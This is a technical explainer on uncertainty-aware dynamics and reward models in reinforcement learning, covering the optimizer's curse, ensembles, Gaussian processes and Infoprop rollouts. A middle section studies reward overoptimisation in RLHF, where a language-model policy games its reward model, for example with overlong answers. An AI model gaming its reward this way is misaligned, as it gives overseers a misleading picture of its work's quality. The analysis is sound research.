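# Uncertainty-aware reward and dynamics models for risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

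## Why optimising against a learned model is dangerous

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. The simplest way is by trial and error in the environment itself. Often this isn't possible, because a robot would break, a patient would be harmed, or nobody can write a formula for what counts as a good answer. Engineers then train a model on data to stand in for the environment or the reward. A *dynamics model* predicts what the environment will do next, and a *reward model* predicts how good an outcome is. The agent then looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward.

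Both kinds of model contain errors, which are usually largest where data are scarce. Searching for the highest predicted value compounds the problem because it favours whatever the model overrates. Research on uncertainty estimation therefore aims to build models that also estimate how wrong their predictions may be, while research on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning aims to train agents that avoid bad outcomes, even if this lowers their average reward.

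### Policies, returns and learned models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects over an episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

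$$Z = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Model-based reinforcement learning trains an agent in a learned copy of the environment. Engineers fit a transition function $\hat{T}$ to recorded transitions and, if the reward is also unknown, a reward predictor $\hat{R}$. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), narrowly defines a "world model" as this pair. The agent practises by generating *rollouts*, which are sequences of predicted states and actions. Generating them takes only computing time. In offline reinforcement learning the dataset is fixed, so the agent cannot check a doubtful prediction against the real environment before deployment.

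In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is learned. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, typically a language model with an added output that produces a single number, learns from these comparisons to score the preferred responses higher. Further training then adjusts the policy, here the language model that writes the responses, to earn higher scores. An alternative, *best-of-n sampling*, needs no further training. It draws $n$ responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods shift the distribution of responses away from the original. Researchers measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and many training set-ups include a *KL penalty* to discourage large shifts.

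### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment or in human judgements, and remains no matter how much data is collected. A delivery robot that has never driven on ice has epistemic uncertainty about its braking distance. After a thousand icy trips it still has aleatoric uncertainty, because ice varies from patch to patch. Human comparisons are also partly random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulated annotators who favour the better response only with some probability, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels differed from those of a noiseless annotator.

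An ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same task, gives a way to estimate the two separately. Suppose that $N$ models each predict the next state as a distribution, and that model $i$ predicts mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Pick one of the models at random and draw a prediction from it. By the law of total variance, the variance of that prediction is

$$\operatorname{Var}(s') = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i^2}_{\text{average within-model variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{variance of the means}},$$

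where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. The average within-model variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the means is the disagreement within the ensemble and estimates epistemic uncertainty. Take three models that each predict a robot's next position with a variance of 0.04. In a familiar state their means are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so disagreement adds less than 0.01. In an unfamiliar state the means are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, and disagreement adds about 0.43, more than ten times the within-model part.

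An agent that looks only at the sum of the two variances treats them alike. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) treat this as an advantage in *One Risk to Rule Them All*. They show that, under Gaussian assumptions, the two variances add up in the predicted value of the next state, so a single aversion to variability steers the agent away from both gaps in the data and inherently risky actions. But the decomposition misses mistakes that all the models have learned, because their means then agree and the variance of the means is close to zero even though the prediction is wrong.

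### Why maximisation selects errors

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the underlying statistical effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value happens to be overestimated. The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook illustration by Russell and Norvig in which all options are worth exactly 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then about 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty is about 2.

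Real differences between the options weaken the effect, but slowly. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the average disappointment with three options falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 at two. (The original article had given 0.22 and 0.05, the result of a simulation error.) *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), on systems that propose changes to a language model and keep whichever measures best, contains a general formula. Leaving aside any error common to all $K$ candidates, the best-measured one overstates its true gain by

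$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

on average. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ standard normal draws. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates and with the share of noise.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, as assumed so far, the analyst is disappointed by the outcome, but the top-ranked option is still the sensible pick. In reinforcement learning, an agent knows some actions well and others hardly at all, so some estimates are much noisier than others, and the top-ranked action may no longer be the sensible pick.

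An agent might have a hundred possible actions, ten of which it has tried many times. Those ten each have a true value of 1, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of 0.1. It has hardly tried the other ninety, which each have a true value of 0 and an estimate with a standard error of 1. The errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The highest estimate among the ten well-tried actions will be about 1.15. Each of the other ninety has roughly a one-in-eight chance of an estimate above that, so about eleven of them will have one, and the highest will be about 2.5. The agent chooses that action and receives 0, although any of the ten well-tried actions was worth 1.

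An obvious repair is *pessimism*: lower each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. Subtracting two standard deviations takes the best unknown action from about 2.5 to about 0.5 and the best known action from 1.15 to 0.95. The known action now wins. (It wins usually. In about 13% of repetitions some unknown action has an error so large that it survives the deduction.)

Now suppose the model wrongly estimates an error of 0.1 for the unknown actions as well. The deduction shrinks to 0.2, the unknown action still scores about 2.3, and the agent again chooses an action worth nothing.

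| | True value | Best estimate | Less two true standard deviations | Less two reported ones, if the model reports 0.1 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known actions | 1 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ninety unknown actions | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The example raises two questions. The first is how uncertainty should change the decision. Subtracting two standard deviations is an arbitrary choice, and it can make the agent too cautious. If one of the ninety actions were really worth 2 and its estimate came out at 2, the deduction would reduce it to 0 and the agent would pass over its best action. An agent that can still experiment might treat the uncertainty as a reason to try that action. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian method, in which the analyst starts from a prior distribution over the true values and pulls each estimate toward the prior mean, more strongly the less precise the estimate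 is. With a normal prior that matches the mean and variance of the hundred true values (0.1 and 0.09), the highest estimate among the unknown actions drops to about 0.3 and the highest among the known ones to about 1.05. With a vaguer prior of mean 0 and variance 1, they come out at about 1.2 and 1.1, and the agent picks the bad action. Readers of the blog post raised the same worry in the comments, and one pointed out that it is not obvious which prior to use.

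The reported uncertainty must also be accurate for the actions the optimiser chooses. Both the deduction and the Bayesian correction rely on the unknown actions being correctly assigned an error of 1. Ordinary test data cannot confirm this, because they come from situations the model has already seen examples of, and the optimiser chooses actions outside those situations.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this danger, though from outside reinforcement learning. It covers the common practice of fitting a model of outcomes to past data, choosing a decision rule that does well according to such a model, and reporting the gain that a model predicts. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported such gains, 53 used this method. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees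 in cities, matching a real programme closely but ensuring that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The standard method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

Many papers defend the practice on the ground that their models are accurate, stable and well calibrated on held-out data. Bastani and colleagues constructed cases that meet all these conditions but where the promised gain is still arbitrarily far from the real one. They explain that a model can have a bias that is small on the historical data but large on the decisions a new policy favours. Training a separate model for the evaluation does not help if it has the same bias. By the same reasoning, an ensemble whose members share a bias would show little disagreement about it. The critique does not show that the actual refugee programme failed, and after Bastani and colleagues shared it, the original researchers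 did establish gains using estimates that need no outcome model.

### Model exploitation and reward overoptimisation

When the learned part is the dynamics, researchers call this selection effect *model exploitation*: the policy takes actions that the model wrongly predicts will lead to high reward. Rigter and colleagues illustrate it with a single-step problem in which the reward is the value of the next state. They fit an ensemble to a dataset and used a standard algorithm to maximise the predicted average reward. The best action within the data was 0.4, but the algorithm chose 1, which lies outside the data. Problems with many steps leave far more room for exploitation, because a policy that plans over a long rollout is in effect choosing among an enormous number of action sequences, and prediction errors can compound from step to step.

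When the learned model is a reward model, this problem is called *reward overoptimisation* or, in many papers, reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) describes it as what happens when the reward model's score rises while the true quality of the responses levels off or gets worse. Length is a typical example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any that people compared.

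With both dynamics models and reward models, an optimiser searches a large space for high predictions and finds overestimates among them. The error is easier to detect in a dynamics model, because a robot with a faulty one falls over and its real return can be measured. A language model with a faulty reward model produces text that scores well, and finding out that the text is bad takes more of the expensive human judgement that the reward model was supposed to replace.

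### Measuring the rise and fall of true reward

That expense long kept anyone from measuring reward overoptimisation carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided it by replacing the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from their starting point.

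The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, reached a peak and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gain erodes. Both take different values for the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results of an experiment they ran later, up to $n = 60{,}000$.

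Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak gold score. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. The size of the policy made little difference: the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

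Why does the gold score fall, when it could just level off? Gao and colleagues start from a proxy $\hat{X} = X + Z$ that equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

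This is the optimizer's curse with equal noise, where the gold reward lags behind the proxy but always rises with it. Equal noise can't explain a fall in the gold reward, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to responses so unlike the training data that the proxy's score no longer tracks their quality, as with the ever longer answers.

The example of the hundred actions shows that unequal noise can make the true reward fall, even without systematic bias. Estimates near 1 come mostly from the known actions, whose true reward is 1, while estimates above 1.5 come almost only from the unknown actions, whose true reward is 0. Past a certain point, a higher score therefore indicates a worse action. This kind of noise violates the assumptions behind the formula, a possibility that Gao and colleagues do not rule out. Uncertainty estimates are more promising against such noise than against undetected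 bias, because they could identify which scores are noisy and should be discounted.

The experiment's main weakness is its gold model, which is a neural network of the same family as the proxies and does not capture the gap between what human annotators mark as better and what people really want. Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless found a similar rise-and-fall curve in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

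What Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly was the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues took this up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theoretical model, responses have normally distributed rewards and the policy chooses among them on the basis of $M$ comparisons, within a limit $K$ on the KL divergence. The best attainable gain then grows roughly as

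$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Moving further from the initial policy helps only while $K$ is below about $\log M$. Beyond that, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks selecting errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, but for the smallest proxies plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, and marginally better with noisy labels. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of fixed samples; they did not train a policy or use human labels. If the square-root law holds more widely, extra data would help only slowly, because doubling the attainable gain where comparisons are the bottleneck would require raising their number to its fourth power.

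## Estimating uncertainty in a learned dynamics model

Pessimism and Bayesian shrinkage can protect an agent only if its dynamics model's estimated uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Whether it does depends on the kind of model. In a Gaussian process, this growth follows from the variance formula. Neural networks have no such formula, so engineers usually train several and measure how much they disagree.

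### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Each observation shifts probability toward functions that pass close to it, and where there are no observations, many functions remain plausible. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) uses Gaussian processes to learn robot controllers from very few trials. It fits one process to each dimension of the state. The training inputs are state-action pairs, each written as a single vector $x$, and the targets are the changes in the state over the next time step.

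A kernel sets how much one recorded transition reveals about another:

$$k(x, x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x')^\top \Lambda^{-1} (x - x')\Big).$$

Here $\alpha^2$ is the variance of the predicted change before any data arrive. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds a squared length-scale for each input, which is roughly the distance over which the dynamics vary noticeably. Given recorded changes $y$, the predicted change at a new input $x_*$ has mean and variance

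$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between all recorded inputs, the vector $k_*$ contains the kernel values between $x_*$ and the recorded inputs, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance.

The subtracted term in $v$ is the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty. Far from every recorded input, the entries of $k_*$ approach zero and $v$ returns to $\alpha^2$. For a single recorded transition with one input dimension, $\alpha^2 = 1$, a length-scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, $v$ is 0.01 at the recorded input, 0.64 one unit away and 0.98 two units away. The predicted change also falls toward zero with distance. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) point out in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*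 that the model therefore predicts that the state will stay as it is when the input is far from the data.

The observed changes $y$ affect $v$ only through $\alpha$, the length-scales and the noise variance, which PILCO sets to the values that make the data most probable. If the length-scale in the example were fitted as 5, the variance two units away would be 0.16 instead of 0.98. The variance is certain to grow with distance from the data, but its rate of growth depends on the fitted length-scale and on the assumption that the dynamics are about equally smooth everywhere.

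To evaluate a policy, PILCO predicts many steps ahead, and after the first step the model's input is uncertain. PILCO represents the current state by a Gaussian distribution and averages the prediction over that distribution and the functions that remain plausible. The result is not Gaussian, but its mean and variance have exact formulas. PILCO therefore uses *moment matching*, which approximates the result by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and takes that Gaussian as the input to the next step. The rollout yields an expected cost and the gradient needed to improve the policy.

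With this method, a real cart learned to swing up a hanging pole and balance it after 17.5 seconds of experience. A cart with a two-link pendulum needed 60 to 90 seconds, and a simulated unicycle needed about 30. These problems were small, with at most 12 state dimensions. The computation needed for moment matching rises steeply with the amount of data and the number of state dimensions. A smooth kernel is also a poor fit for robots whose feet or hands make and break contact, and a standard Gaussian process assumes the same level of noise in every state.

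### Ensembles of probabilistic networks

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. Their method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), set the pattern for much later work. Each network receives a state and an action and outputs a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a diagonal covariance matrix $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next state. Training minimises the Gaussian likelihood loss

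$$\sum_{n} \big(\mu_\theta - s_{n+1}\big)^\top \Sigma_\theta^{-1} \big(\mu_\theta - s_{n+1}\big) + \log\det \Sigma_\theta,$$

where both outputs depend on the state and action of transition $n$. The first term measures the prediction error relative to the predicted variance, and the second penalises large variances. In one dimension, if the squared error around some state averages 0.04, the best variance to predict there is 0.04. The network can thus learn that some states are noisier than others, which covers aleatoric uncertainty.

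The loss sums only over recorded transitions, so it does not constrain the variance anywhere else. Chua and colleagues found that on unfamiliar states the predicted variance sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes exploded. They limited it to between its lowest and highest values on the training data, which helped significantly. Outside the data, the variance is still arbitrary within that range.

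Epistemic uncertainty has to come from the differences between the five networks. They differ because each starts from its own random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn from the dataset with replacement and has as many transitions as the dataset. If the dataset is large, each sample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. To check the effect, Chua and colleagues fitted an ensemble to 2,000 noisy points sampled from a sine curve, leaving a wide gap in the middle. The networks' predictions agreed near the points and tended to diverge away from them.

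The loss has no term that encourages this divergence. Where data are missing, the networks' predictions are unconstrained, and their different initial weights usually lead them to extrapolate differently. If the architecture pushes all five toward the same extrapolation, their predictions will agree there even if they are wrong.

PETS plans its actions instead of using a separate policy. At each step it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest average predicted reward, carries out the first action and plans again. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading methods that learn without a dynamics model. On the simplest task, a cart and pole, a Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better than PETS.

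Chua and colleagues tested PETS with parts of the model removed. The full ensemble with predicted noise performed best overall, followed by a single network with predicted noise, an ensemble without it, and a single network without it. Predicting noise alone therefore helped somewhat more than using an ensemble alone. PETS maximises average reward, so it does not directly penalise actions on which the networks disagree. The ensemble helps because an overestimate by one of its five networks raises the average by only a fifth of that error.

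### Scoring the disagreement

Methods that react to uncertainty have to reduce the five predictions to a single number. Write $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ for the mean and covariance from member $i$ of $N$, and $\bar\mu$ for the average mean. The simplest score is the spread of the means,

$$u_{\text{means}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert \mu_i - \bar\mu \rVert^2,$$

which leaves out the noise that the members predict. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead took the largest predicted variance,

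$$u_{\max} = \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i \rVert_F,$$

where the subscript $F$ denotes the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They wanted a score that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and they acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. It contains no comparison of the means at all. It rises in an unfamiliar state only if at least one member happens to predict a large variance there, which the loss does not ensure.

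The total standard deviation of the ensemble is the square root of the total variance from the previous section. In one dimension, with $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance from member $i$,

$$u_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i^2 + u_{\text{means}}}.$$

An estimate that combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty suits a method that deliberately treats the two alike, such as that of Rigter and colleagues. It cannot direct exploration, because an agent that seeks high uncertainty will keep returning to states that are merely noisy.

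A fourth option compares whole predicted distributions. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, used the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, this takes the normalised geometric mean $g \propto \sqrt{pq}$ and averages the KL divergences from $p$ to $g$ and from $q$ to $g$. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ it comes to

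$$\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2},$$

and averaging over all pairs gives a score for the ensemble. Noise now appears in the denominator, so the same gap between means counts for less in a noisy state. The divergence also rises when members agree on the mean but not on the variance.

The table applies these scores to the robot example from the previous section. In that example, three models nearly agreed in a familiar state and disagreed widely in an unfamiliar one, and each predicted a variance of 0.04 in both. The table adds a familiar but slippery state, where the models predict the same means as in the first familiar state but a variance of 0.4.

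| Score | Familiar | Familiar but slippery | Unfamiliar | Effect of aleatoric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of means | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.43 | None directly |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 | Raises the score |
| Total standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.68 | Raises the score |
| Average pairwise divergence | 0.06 | 0.006 | 4.0 | Lowers the score |

The total standard deviation is nearly the same in the slippery and unfamiliar states, and the largest predicted variance does not flag the unfamiliar one. The second result depends on the assumption that all three members predict low noise there. A real network might predict high noise, but the loss does not train it to.

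### The sampling error of a small ensemble

Five networks are a small sample of all the networks that the same training procedure could have produced. If their predictions follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from $N$ of them has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-1}},$$

or about 71% for five members. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give this figure for ensembles of reward models, but the same formula applies to dynamics models. With ten members the error is still 47%, and getting it down to 10% would take about 200. Dividing by $N$ and not by $N-1$, as in the spread of means above, also makes the estimate 20% too low on average when there are five members.

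The low estimates are the dangerous ones for an optimiser. With five members, the estimated variance is below a quarter of its true value about 9% of the time. In the earlier example, about eight of the ninety unknown actions would have a reported standard deviation less than half the true one, so a penalty of two reported standard deviations would deduct less than one true standard deviation from each. The five networks are also fixed during planning, so an underestimate in some region persists until retraining, and the optimiser has time to find it.

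Averaging over many state dimensions reduces the error if the dimensions vary independently, but they may not, because the same five networks predict all of them.

### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

A long rollout feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. The simplest approach follows the average prediction and ignores the uncertainty, so small biases can build up unnoticed. PETS instead follows 20 *particles*, or simulated copies of the state, and at each step draws every particle's next state from one ensemble member's predicted distribution. Chua and colleagues tested TS1, in which each particle switches to a randomly chosen member at every step, and TS∞, in which each particle keeps the same member throughout.

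TS1 and TS∞ can give very different uncertainty estimates. Suppose a robot moves forward by the same unknown distance at every step, with no noise, and the members' estimates of that distance have a standard deviation of 0.1. With TS∞, a particle whose member overestimates the distance by 0.1 is 2.5 too far along after 25 steps, and the standard deviation across particles is 2.5. With TS1, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the standard deviation is only $0.1 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.5$. Because the real robot has one set of dynamics, a model that is wrong about the distance is wrong in the same direction at every step, so 2.5 is the better estimate of the uncertainty in the robot's position.

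Having each particle keep the same member throughout the rollout also lets us separate the two kinds of uncertainty at any point. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance among particles that share a member, averaged over members, and epistemic uncertainty is the variance between the members' average positions.

PILCO has the same shortcoming as TS1. It builds on earlier work that treated model uncertainty as noise uncorrelated over time. Deisenroth and colleagues contrast that approach with sampling the model's parameters, which preserves the correlation. For a Gaussian process, the counterpart of TS∞ is to draw a whole function and use it for the entire trajectory. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) develops an efficient way to draw such functions and compares it with PILCO's moment matching on the cart-pole task.

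In the experiments with PETS, however, the propagation method made little difference, and the choice of model mattered much more. One likely reason is that PETS maximises average reward. In the robot example, TS1 and TS∞ give the same average position and differ only in the spread, which has little effect on average reward. The difference matters more for an objective that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. PETS also replans after every real step, which keeps errors from building up in practice.

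### Infoprop rollouts

Rollouts used to train an agent should resemble what the real environment would produce, so they should not include the ensemble's uncertainty about the dynamics. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that rollouts using a new ensemble member at each step contain both the environment's noise and the disagreement among members. This makes the simulated environment look more random than the real one, increasingly so as the rollout continues. Their alternative, *Infoprop*, removes the disagreement, or epistemic uncertainty, and tracks how much it has distorted the rollout.

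Infoprop borrows from the theory of noisy communication channels, with the real dynamics as the signal and model error as the noise. In one dimension, let $\bar\sigma^2$ be the average variance within members and $\delta^2$ the variance of their means. Each step begins by drawing a next state $\hat s$ from a random member, as in TS1. Infoprop then asks which real next state might lie behind this noisy observation. For Gaussian distributions the answer is a distribution with

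$$\text{mean } \bar\mu + \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \delta^2}(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\bar\sigma^2 \delta^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \delta^2},$$

and the rollout continues from a state drawn from it. If the members agree perfectly, $\delta^2$ is zero and the next state is simply $\hat s$. If they disagree widely, $\hat s$ carries little information and the mean stays close to $\bar\mu$. Averaged over all possible $\hat s$, the variance of the next state is exactly $\bar\sigma^2$, so the disagreement no longer adds randomness.

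Sampling directly from a Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2$ would give the same distribution, but Infoprop goes through $\hat s$ to obtain the remaining variance, which measures how uncertain the real next state is given the model's output. Infoprop converts this variance to an entropy and sums the entropies along the rollout. In the robot example, the remaining variance is 0.006 in the familiar state and 0.037 in the unfamiliar one.

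A rollout stops when the model's entropy for any dimension of the state exceeds either a single-step threshold or a threshold for the whole rollout. The single-step threshold is the 99th percentile of the entropies that the model produces on recorded transitions. The whole-rollout threshold is 100 times the 1st percentile, which is the total entropy of about a hundred very accurate steps. Frauenknecht and colleagues used these settings on every task without further tuning. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) later reused the single-step threshold to identify where a model is certain enough to train a safety filter.

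On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Infoprop rollouts ran for up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for the older method MBPO and at most 10 for MACURA, an earlier method from the same group. The longer rollouts still matched the real data more closely, at least in the one state dimension plotted in the main comparison. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) also reports that ordinary trajectory sampling systematically overestimates randomness as errors accumulate, while Infoprop stays close to the environment. Agents trained on Infoprop rollouts matched or outperformed those trained with MACURA on several tasks, but learning became unstable on the humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the learner overfitted, which better simulated data would not fix.

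Infoprop assumes that the members' average is unbiased wherever the rollout goes and that the members do not underestimate the noise. In the example of the moving robot, the average of five independent estimates would still be off by about 0.045 per step, or 1.1 after 25 steps, and an Infoprop rollout would have no spread to reflect this error. The entropy also depends on the estimated noise, because the remaining variance can never exceed $\bar\sigma^2$. Where the members predict almost no noise, this variance stays small no matter how much they disagree. Infoprop is therefore better suited to producing realistic training data than to measuring how uncertain a long prediction is.

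### Ensembles attached to latent dynamics models

When the observations are camera images, predicting every pixel is impractical. A latent dynamics model compresses each image into a short vector of features and predicts how that vector changes. The most common design is the *recurrent state space model* (RSSM), which the Dreamer family of agents uses. One part infers the current latent state $z_t$ from the latest image and the previous latent state and action. Another part, the transition model, predicts $z_t$ without the image, so it can generate rollouts on its own.

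Researchers usually train a single RSSM and attach an ensemble of small predictors, because training several complete RSSMs would take more computation and each would learn its own features, so their predictions would not be comparable. Berger and colleagues used five predictors, each of which predicts a distribution for $z_t$ from $z_{t-1}$ and the previous action. The predictors learn to match the latent state that the RSSM infers once it has the next image, using the same Gaussian likelihood loss as PETS. The divergence between their predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

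Here the RSSM generates the rollout and the ensemble only scores each step, whereas in PETS the ensemble members generate the rollout themselves. Unlike the PETS members, the predictors also share one set of features. If the RSSM encodes two different situations as the same latent state, all five predictors receive the same input and can agree on a prediction that is wrong for one of the situations. Agreement shows that the latent transition is easy to predict from the training data, not that it matches the real environment. Berger and colleagues found that over long rollouts the predictors can still agree when the transition does not match the environment, as a later section describes.

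### Dropout and single networks

An ensemble of five networks takes roughly five times the computation of one, which makes single-network estimates attractive. One option is dropout, which was developed to prevent overfitting and switches off a random subset of a network's units in every pass. If dropout stays on during prediction, repeated passes give different answers, and their spread can replace ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines dropout with trajectory sampling. On an inverted pendulum, the method reached a set level of performance in three episodes, compared with four for PETS and 58 for MBPO. On a robot pushing task, it needed 39% fewer episodes than PETS. Each result comes from only three runs, and because the results measure learning speed, they are only indirect evidence about the uncertainty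 estimates.

A very small case shows why the spread under dropout may not be epistemic. Take a network with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$, or 0 if dropout removes the weight, which happens with probability $p$. Let the true relation be $y = bx$ plus noise. With enough data, training by squared error gives $w = b$, and the variance of the prediction across passes is

$$p(1-p)\,b^2 x^2.$$

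The uncertainty estimated with dropout doesn't shrink as more data arrive, although epistemic uncertainty should. A larger network can learn to compensate for missing units on inputs near the training data, but the size of every uncertainty estimate still depends on the dropout rate, which the user has to choose.

Other methods train one network to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. In the simplest version the network predicts a mean $m$, a noise variance $v_a$ and a variance $v_e$ for its own uncertainty about the mean. Under this model the next state $s'$ is Gaussian with variance $v_a + v_e$, and the likelihood loss is

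$$\frac{(s' - m)^2}{v_a + v_e} + \log(v_a + v_e).$$

Only the sum of the two variances appears, so a network that puts everything into $v_a$ achieves exactly the same loss as one that puts everything into $v_e$. One could instead average the ordinary Gaussian loss over the network's own distribution for the mean, which gives

$$\frac{(s' - m)^2 + v_e}{v_a} + \log v_a.$$

This loss is lowest at $v_e = 0$, whether the dataset contains ten transitions or ten million.

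*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) makes the general form of this objection for classifiers, arguing that minimising the proposed losses does not lead a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens et al., 2024) extends the analysis to regression, the case that matters for dynamics models. Practical methods usually add a regularisation term that favours higher reported uncertainty, so the reported amount depends on the weight an engineer chooses for that term.

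Defenders can argue that many applications need only a ranking, but this works only if the ranking holds outside the training data, which the loss does not guarantee either. If unfamiliar transitions do reliably score higher than familiar ones, an engineer can tune the penalty weight to compensate for a wrong scale, as Yu and colleagues already do with their ensemble score. Jürgens and colleagues themselves describe such measures as relative, not absolute.

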